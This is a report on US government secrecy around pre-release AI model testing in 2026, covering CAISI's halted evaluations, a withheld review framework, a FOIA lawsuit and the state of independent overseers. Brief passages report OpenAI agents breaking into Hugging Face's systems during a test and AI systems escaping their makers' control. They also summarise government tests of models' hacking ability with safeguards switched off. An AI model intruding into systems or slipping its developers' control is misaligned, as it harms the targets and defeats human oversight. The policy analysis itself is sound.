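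Like the NNSA's list of nuclear indicators, the clearinghouse could let a secret finding protect people who never see it. Customers would get the repaired software without learning how good models have become at finding such flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems gives attackers a tempting target.

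### The June halt and the reports that followed it

In the second week of June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. The Journal's sources described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials annoyed at Cairncross because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI had talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's role, and White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow down new products. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she gave no reason for the halt.

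A presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI in national security had already directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of advanced AI. Its section on AI threats left CAISI out.

Yet CAISI published again in July. The apparent contradiction between the halt and the later reports is easier to sort out with the dates side by side:

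| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Second week of June | The press reports the instruction to stop |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
| August | They update the Kimi K3 assessment; members of Congress begin to ask why reports have stopped |
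| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the office has stopped publishing its research |

The administration ordered CAISI to stop in June, but two more reports followed, the last dated 12 August. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved the two reports individually. Neither CAISI nor the White House has said which. The change came earlier for American models, whose pre-release tests on NIST's list date from late 2024, a year and a half before the June order.

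The two July reports are detailed. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its safeguards let it help develop attacks on software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass any safeguards it has.

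UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that its designers had built in a path for the attacker.

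The testers included American models for comparison but did not name them. The most cyber-capable American models got through 28.5 steps on average. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, those models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for these runs. The government had therefore measured how well American models on the market could attack a company's network, but it gave the public only an anonymous average. National security is a weak explanation for leaving out the names, because UK AISI has published comparable results that name OpenAI's models.

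### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Within two weeks of signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad or provide to foreigners, but these stopped sales altogether (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nearly three weeks later, Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

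The public learned the broad reasons for the government's action and that the government was now satisfied. But the public had no technical account of what the models could do that others could not, which safeguard had failed, or what Anthropic had changed. Without one, outsiders could not judge whether the ban had been necessary or the repair good enough.

The question matters more in Anthropic's case because the administration had other reasons to dislike the company. It had removed a CAISI director over his past job there, and the defense secretary had posted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever". The government lifted the ban quickly, which is consistent with either a real flaw that engineers fixed in under three weeks or a show of force that had served its purpose. A short technical summary with the attack method removed could have helped outsiders judge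 which explanation was right.

The episode also made the new review less voluntary in practice. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a cyber model. Both companies had just seen a competitor lose its best products for weeks. Neither was legally required to cooperate, but both had reason to think that refusing might hurt their business.

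### The framework that only companies have seen

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 4 August White House staff went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* described it as recently completed, while Forlini's sources called it a draft. Later accounts agree that the White House finalised it in August. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. A FOIA lawsuit now seeks its release.

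The public knows the contents only through anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. These sources had attended the meetings or heard accounts of them, and many presumably work for companies with an interest in the rules. Their versions broadly agree, but outsiders cannot check them against the text.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A source in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, independently complained about this. One person told Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

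If this is accurate, the framework departs from the order, which made coverage depend on cyber ability whatever the type of model. The framework leaves out open models however well they can hack, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion is partly practical, since most of the open models that worry Washington are Chinese, their developers are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review, and CAISI can test the models without permission once they are released. But by then it is too late to delay them, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kimi K3 could already break into a small, poorly defended network when told to.

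Other leaked terms concern how the review works:

- Officials from several agencies examine the models, with no single office in charge.
- The government keeps them in high-security environments and logs everyone who uses them.
- Access for "employees" is limited during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using the model, but it could equally refer to government employees.
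- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

Late submission means officials test roughly what customers will get. It also leaves little time to change a model if officials find something alarming, and their tests don't cover what the company does with the model internally during development.

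The framework reportedly has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by unreleased models. This gap was conspicuous in August 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. American companies have no agreed procedure for reporting such incidents, and Congress has passed no law on reporting them, while the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

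Companies that attended the August meeting had earlier received a draft and sent back changes. At the meeting they could read the final text but not scan or photograph it, so they have to rely on memory. An engineer deciding next spring whether a model qualifies for review may be working from a colleague's recollection.

### What the order made secret and what officials chose to withhold

The order accounts for only part of this secrecy:

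| Information | Treatment in the order | What officials have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the cyber benchmark | Classified | Kept them secret |
| Threshold for a covered model | Part of the classified process | Kept it secret |
| Developers' technical details | "Appropriate" nondisclosure terms | Kept them confidential |
| Assessments of particular models | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Published none |
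| The framework | No rule on publication | Withheld it |
| Names of participants and trusted partners | No rule on publication | Published no list |
| CAISI's public reports | No mention | Halted them in June, then released two on Chinese models |

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan to withhold the framework. An official later told Axios only that work with industry to implement it was continuing. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else.

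Officials could make a reasonable case for withholding some passages of the framework. If it describes where the government stores unreleased models and who can enter the room, publishing those details could help someone steal the models. Companies may also speak more freely about weaknesses in their products when competitors and reporters cannot see the terms. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, which every developer has to understand to comply.

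### Objections from several directions

Criticism came from groups that seldom agree about AI. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, argued that an evaluation is useful because it provides a second opinion on a company's claims. He argued that if nobody can see the evaluators, their criteria or their results, people have to take the word of the White House and the companies, and may see approvals as favours and refusals as punishment. He accepted that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but saw no justification for hiding definitions and criteria. He also asked whether a company could still be held liable for a false safety claim that the government had approved.

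The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is much friendlier to regulation, made a similar complaint. Its senior fellow Aya Ibrahim said in an interview the institute republished that the public could not judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks or see which firms were shaping the framework. Hickok compared the review with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria or keep records that courts and experts can examine later. The order does not require an unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

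Londoño's argument assumes that the basic aim of any evaluation is to reassure the public, but the order presents the review mainly as a way to defend computer networks. A secret review can help with that defense if it gives hospitals and banks time to patch their systems. But it cannot give the public evidence that a model is safe, and officials would be misusing a completed review if they cited it as such.

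Nolan reported that only a handful of companies took part, and that smaller and open-source labs feared customers would prefer closed models because they seem to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Others saw an advantage in being excluded, since companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles. Without the text, a small company cannot tell which of these applies to it.

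Some critics want the rules changed as well as published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight of frontier models into a civilian-led framework. Publishing the current framework would not satisfy either of them, but it would let them argue about what it requires.

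### The White House takes over the testers

In late September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments cover internal evaluations of models, external audits and oversight by company boards. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep them.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. The force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its remit includes standards, cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming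 SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It could therefore fill the incident-reporting gap that the framework reportedly left.

Trump said that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). That is a wider group than the August meeting included. But the force's head also runs the intelligence agencies, a job that gives him the power to declassify intelligence but also accustoms him to protecting it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns on civil liberties, thinks such appointments present AI model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

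CAISI, by now renamed CAISSI, was also moving closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official spoke of coordination problems. On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In July, Transformer had put the gap at nearly sixfold.

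Critics fear that officials close to the President could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Some observers hope the move might give a small office more influence and money, and both outcomes are possible. A tester close to the President can get a dangerous model delayed more quickly than one low in the Commerce Department, but can also more easily be told to keep the reasons secret. An informal reporting line makes such an instruction harder to trace because it may leave no written order for a committee or court to request.

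The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed instead to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Sacks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role remained for government testing when the administration was also encouraging the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire evaluators. Those companies can dismiss a hired evaluator or limit what it sees.

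## Freedom of information requests for AI records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets citizens request the unpublished framework and sue the agencies if they refuse to release it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian uses of government power, has done both. By the end of October 2026, its lawsuit had produced a list of 30 records but none of the records themselves.

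### From request to judge

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can send a federal agency a written request for records without giving a reason. The request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. It covers only documents that already exist, so an agency does not have to answer a question, write a summary or run a test. FOIA does not apply to Congress, the courts, private companies or White House staff who only advise the President.

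An agency has 20 working days to say whether it will comply with a request. Requesters whose main work is informing the public can ask for faster treatment if the matter is urgent, and the agency must decide whether to grant it within ten calendar days. Staff then search their files and may withhold material only if one of the law's nine exemptions covers it. Even then, they must foresee that releasing it would harm the interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. They must release any part they can reasonably separate, so a request for an AI evaluation with attack instructions in an appendix should produce the evaluation without the appendix.

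A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue, and one who hears nothing by the deadline can sue immediately. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency must prove that an exemption applies.

Requesters still have to argue about documents they have never seen. A federal appeals court in Washington addressed this problem in 1973, in a case brought by Robert Vaughn, a law professor seeking the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The court required the government to itemise what it was withholding and match each item to an exemption, in a list now known as a Vaughn index. Agencies usually support the index with sworn statements, and the judge can read the documents in private if the statements are not enough.

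### Four exemptions

Four of the nine exemptions matter in the dispute over the framework:

| Exemption | What it protects | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information that officials have properly classified under an executive order | Tasks in the NSA's cyber benchmark |
| 3 | Information that another statute shields from disclosure | Weapon designs under the Atomic Energy Act |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information from outside the government | A developer's description of its safety filter |
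| 5 | Internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit | A lawyer's advice on delaying a model |

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute protects from disclosure, so its scope depends on the wording of that statute. A Justice Department table of such statutes includes the Inspector General Act, which protects the names of employees who complain to an agency's internal watchdog.

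Exemption 5 covers several privileges. The deliberative process privilege protects the advice and drafts that precede a decision, so that staff can speak frankly, but it does not protect the decision itself. Attorney-client privilege protects legal advice. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, but only those connected with advising the President. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026), the Justice Department used this privilege to withhold a legal memo on the President's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. The department had first estimated it would need several years to decide whether to release the memo.

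### Neither confirm nor deny

An agency may refuse even to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. If a reporter asked the NSA for its evaluation of an unannounced model, refusing to release the evaluation would reveal that the agency had tested the model. If the NSA said it had no records, a company could learn that the agency had not examined its competitor's model. To keep either fact secret, the agency has to give the same response whether or not it has records.

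Agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their reason is weak. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026), the FBI would not confirm or deny having records of payments to social media companies, although it had publicly acknowledged reimbursing Twitter for legal requests. The FBI relied on a law enforcement exemption, not on national security. The group requested the records in January 2023 and was still asking a court in June 2026 to order their release. This is the plaintiff's account, but a delay that long would by itself keep a requester from learning about an AI model while it was still current.

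### Why courts defer on national security

A judge's independent review has the least effect when the records are classified. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether a classification was justified. The next year Congress overrode President Ford's veto to let judges inspect classified records and decide whether officials had classified them properly. But the legislators who negotiated the change expected courts to give "substantial weight" to agencies' sworn explanations. In the federal courts in Washington, an agency usually wins if its explanation is reasonably detailed and plausible, nothing in the record contradicts it, and there is no sign of bad faith.

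The argument for judges deferring to agencies is that a judge sees one document at a time and cannot know what a foreign intelligence service already knows or what the document would add. Judges would have particular trouble with a classified AI benchmark, because they would have to predict whether developers could game a published threshold.

The objection to deference is that it favours the same officials who have reasons to classify too much. The requester's lawyers cannot test the officials' prediction of harm because they have not read the document, and few judges want to be responsible for a dangerous release. The case for deference is also weaker when the document is a set of administrative terms, because judges regularly read agreements on confidentiality and access, while they know little about hacking benchmarks.

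### The request for the framework

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also sought the terms of participation, the names of the companies and the legal authority for Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group did not seek classified information and that its requests did not cover the benchmark or its thresholds.

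ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need "more than 20 days due to limited resources", according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a statement by one of the group's lawyers. The office reported 239 backlogged requests for January to March, and in the following quarter it received 13 requests, processed 110 and reduced the backlog to 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). At that rate, a new request at the back of the queue would wait about four months.

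Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, before the ordinary 20-day deadline had passed, because none of the four agencies had agreed to expedite its request. It asked the court to order the agencies to search for records by 15 September and to release them, or give reasons for withholding them, by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that a later victory would be of little use because Congress was deciding whether to renew a law that Gold Eagle relied on, California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards, and new models were passing through the review.

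In a joint status report on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the Gold Eagle terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for lists of the companies that were taking part or that officials had invited or considered.

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it withheld everything, although the government had reached an agreement with the group in September. Narrowing a request makes the search easier but does not oblige the government to release the records it finds.

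### What the index reveals

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy posted online. According to the index, the agencies found 60 pages and could not reasonably separate any part for release:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
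| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government has now disclosed the framework's title, date and length. Seven pages is short for everything the President's order asked the framework to cover, so either the terms are very general or much of the detail is elsewhere.

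The messages, all emails except for one letter from the Commerce Department, identify the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Around that time OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners vetted by the government, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available only to a list of approved organisations. Bot Mutiny's account does not name the model or models in the messages, but the dates suggest that officials were deciding who could use advanced models before they had finished the rules for doing so.

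The draft order is the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. It contains discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. An adequate search should have found any later legal opinion the agencies have on either programme. Protect Democracy did not sue the Office of Legal Counsel, so an opinion held only by that office could exist without appearing in the index.

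The index lists nothing described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the terms may be held by the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. Both helped launch the clearinghouse, but they are not defendants either.

### Testing the government's reasons

The government needs only one valid exemption for each part it withholds. Its claim that Exemption 1 covers the framework seems hard to reconcile with what officials had suggested in August. Protect Democracy quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them. The Next Web reported at the time that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The President's order also describes the benchmarking, but not the framework, as "classified".

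There are several possible explanations. The official may have been speaking loosely, since the remark does not name the framework. Officials may have classified the framework later. Under the Obama administration's rules, they can classify records even after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document and with the personal involvement or under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification. Or perhaps only some passages are classified, possibly because they refer to the threshold. The government would then have to explain why it cannot release the rest.

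The companies' role makes it harder to defend withholding the entire framework under Exemption 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and staff from several companies later read the final text at the White House. If the text was classified at the time, those readers needed clearances. Showing a document to selected companies in confidence does not normally forfeit Exemption 1, but a judge could reasonably ask why every paragraph was too dangerous to release to the public if company staff could safely read it.

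ONCD wrote in the letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny. None of the three classification levels uses that standard. Secret requires "serious" damage and Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave" damage, so it is unclear which level the government is claiming. This may just be careless drafting, and a judge would give more weight to the document's markings and to a sworn statement from an official with classification authority.

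For Exemption 3, ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September, a month before the letter. The Senate had voted to extend it to 11 December, while the House's version of the funding bill contained no extension. ONCD's claim does not depend on which version prevailed, because the law was in force on the dates of all the records for which ONCD cites it. The law had lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, but its expiry clause continues to protect information that companies shared under it beforehand.

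It is less clear that the law covers these records. It shields "cyber threat indicators", such as descriptions of an attack or a software flaw, and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. The framework is a set of rules that the government wrote and showed to companies. Officials might argue that early testing is a defensive measure, but the law defines these as measures applied to a computer system to stop a threat. A list of approved customers fits the law's categories even less well.

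The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names under Exemption 4. ONCD says the names come from confidential customer lists, which companies usually keep private. Publishing them could also show hackers which organisations hold an unreleased model. But the messages record the government's own decisions about who gets a valuable head start. Dates and general descriptions of the partners, such as "a hospital group" or "a bank", might be releasable without exposing anyone's customers.

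Exemption 5 is a strong ground for withholding the draft order, since it is meant to protect drafts and legal advice. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) states that its response letters confirm that staff have considered foreseeable harm, but a court would want to know what harm they foresaw. The exemption is a much weaker ground for withholding the framework, which seems to be a finished policy and which officials shared with companies that have their own interests in it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a request for the text and told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the agencies had no executive privilege to invoke. His statement is too broad, because agencies can withhold documents to protect the President's privilege. But it would be hard to present the text as confidential advice to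 the President after company staff had read it.

The dispute over the framework's text will therefore probably depend on Exemption 1, where courts are most inclined to believe the government. Protect Democracy has an unusually good reply because an official's words seem to contradict the government's claim, and the text is only 60 pages, short enough for the judge to read in full. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by early November.

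### An earlier suit over AI records

In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, requested records from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and sued the commission the same month. Congress had created the commission the year before to study AI and national defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and it met in private.

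The government argued that the commission was not an agency and that FOIA did not apply to it. On 3 December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed, because Congress had expressly established the commission "in the executive branch". By the end of March 2020 the commission had sent EPIC a third batch of records, which included a presentation on China's technology industry. In June the judge ruled that the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to open their meetings and papers to the public.

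These rulings came late. The commission had already published an interim report in November 2019 and had held closed meetings for more than a year before the June decision. But its final report was not due until March 2021, so outsiders still had some months to see its work and respond.

EPIC won on which bodies the law covers, and did not have to persuade the judge that a particular national security secret should be public. Protect Democracy cites the case in its brief, but the agencies it sued have already searched their files and answered under FOIA, so EPIC's main victory does not help with the harder question of exemptions.

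If the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026 only makes recommendations, its own papers could be exempt from both laws that EPIC used. In 1993 an appeals court held that FOIA did not cover a task force chaired by the Vice President and made up largely of cabinet members, because it only advised the President. The new force has a similar membership, and the advisory committee law does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials. Requesters could still ask the Treasury and the intelligence agencies for any copies in their files.

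### What FOIA can reach, and when

Requesters often get an answer only after they sue. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* (2025) describes a suit by the nonprofit Democracy Forward, which had received no response to requests about the use of AI in federal rulemaking. America First Legal's *Complaint* (2026) shows that the conservative legal group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director in February 2026 over a request it had made the previous December. Suing takes money and lawyers, and a case can last through several generations of AI models, so a hospital that wants to know this month whether a new model can break into its network will not find out through FOIA.

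FOIA also does not give requesters access to instructions that nobody wrote down or to the tasks in a properly classified benchmark.

The law is better suited to finished, unclassified reports that officials never published, such as any CAISI assessments that the June halt kept from the public. Protect Democracy's suit does not ask for them, and it names the Commerce Department's export control bureau rather than NIST, which houses CAISI. Exemption 1 would not apply to an unclassified assessment, and the deliberative process privilege generally does not protect facts such as test scores. The developer would probably claim that some passages are confidential, but the agency could redact those. Delay would remain an obstacle, because an assessment of a single model loses most of its value once a better model is on sale, whereas the framework's terms will still matter in 2027 if the government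 is still using them.

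## Overseers who are allowed to see the secrets

Citizens are unlikely to obtain a classified AI test result through FOIA, so they depend on what Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls secrecy surrogates. These overseers find out what officials are doing and press them to correct mistakes. They also give the public some assurance that someone has checked. A surrogate that is not allowed to disclose what it learns can oversee officials well and still fail to reassure the public.

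### What each overseer can do

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can tell the public | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Whatever the executive shares; the intelligence committees see most | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Secrets only after a formal vote | Party leaders, the chamber and voters |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Agency records, and outside documents by subpoena | Unclassified versions of their reports | The President, after notice to Congress |
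| Surveillance court | What the government files in surveillance cases | More facts before it approves a request | Opinions that officials have declassified | Nobody in the executive; the Chief Justice picks the judges for terms of up to seven years |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | Classified records on counterterrorism | Agency records and interviews | Unclassified reports | The President, unless a pending lawsuit goes against him |
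| Companies with cleared staff | Their own work for the government | Nothing, but they can refuse work | What their contracts and secrecy rules allow | The government can withdraw clearances and contracts |

Congress has the strongest powers on paper. Its members need no security clearance, although their staff do, and the law requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. But AI oversight is split among several committees. The NSA answers to the intelligence and armed services committees, and CAISI to the Senate commerce and House science committees, so no committee routinely follows both. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee that overclassification and broad protection for vendors' commercial information thwart congressional oversight. He is an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation,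 a digital rights group that campaigns against government surveillance.

The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so Senator Mike Gravel could read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record in 1971. But colleagues can throw a member off a committee for disclosing secrets against its rules. The lawful route is for the intelligence committee to vote for disclosure, and if the President objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee used its version of this rule in 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI, with the President's approval.

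Committees usually issue subpoenas only with the majority's consent, and in 2026 the President's party chaired every committee. The President cannot dismiss a member of Congress, but party leaders decide who sits on the intelligence committees. In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had cited concerns from Trump's circle, and Johnson denied it.

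Inspectors general are investigators who work inside the agencies. The NSA's could read every test the agency ran on an AI model and check whether the testers followed their own rules. The Commerce Department's could ask why CAISI's reports stopped. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had acted unlawfully, but declined to reinstate them because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Inspectors general now know that the law offers them little protection if they write a report that embarrasses the White House.

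The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges who rule on government requests for intelligence surveillance. They usually hear only the government's side, though since 2015 they have been able to call on outside lawyers in important cases. The President cannot remove them, which makes them the most secure of the overseers. But they would encounter AI only if an agency used it in surveillance they supervise. The NSA does not need their permission to test whether a model can hack into a network.

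### The board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) comes closest to the kind of overseer that classified AI testing would need, because its members can read secret files and it mainly produces public reports. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described it as a nonpartisan board of experts that analyses the executive's counterterrorism actions. Even with all its seats filled, the board would struggle to fit a test of a model's hacking skills within that remit.

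The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has not been at full strength since early 2025. It normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. President Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign and then removed them, which left Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during his first term. Two of the Democrats sued. One of them, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist, and his removal left the board without its technologist just as agencies were adopting AI.

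The law does not expressly stop the President from dismissing members. But in May 2025 a district judge found that dismissal at will conflicts with the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling during the government's appeal, which was still pending in November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reported that the dismissed members' lawyer argued Congress had signalled its wish for an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause from its statute under which members served at the President's pleasure.

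Their case became harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, because the commission wields significant executive power. In October the court left in place a similar ruling about the National Labor Relations Board, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). PCLOB only investigates and advises, so its former members can still argue that the decision does not apply to them. European data protection authorities have asked the European Commission to study the ruling, according to *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026), an article by the Swedish law firm Delphi. The European Union's agreement on sending personal data to the United States relies partly on PCLOB's independence.

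The Record reported that the board cannot open new projects without a quorum, although staff can continue those already approved. Williams therefore could not start an inquiry into AI testing. In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The report largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be searching the data for Americans too rarely. Civil liberties groups dismissed it as the work of one member, and the board replied that a full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024 (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

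Williams has defended the board's independence by pointing out that it had operated with one or two members before and that she had been highly critical of the FBI in a 2023 statement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. Her record is a fair answer to the charge that she simply supports the agencies. But the earlier shortages came from departures and slow appointments. This time she watched three colleagues lose their posts, which gives her a reason to be cautious, and readers cannot tell how much this affects her reports.

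### Companies as overseers

Deeks also counts technology companies among the surrogates, along with foreign allies and American states. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that the government needs these companies' expertise and infrastructure, which gives them some power to limit what the government does. A company cannot order an agency to hand over a document, but it can decline to supply a system for a purpose it thinks unlawful and make the disagreement public.

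Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, including for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. In March 2026, senators wrote to six other companies to ask what access the Pentagon had to their technology and what controls they had against misuse (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The public learned of a serious dispute because one company resisted, and other companies saw that resisting can lead to such a designation.

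Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center doubts that companies will provide much of a check. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies promote their products as a national security necessity and often warn against regulation. Her doubts apply even more to model testing, where the company itself is being examined. If a developer's model exceeds the NSA's threshold, the developer may be the only outsider who knows, and it has customers and investors who would rather not hear it.

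### The phone records programme

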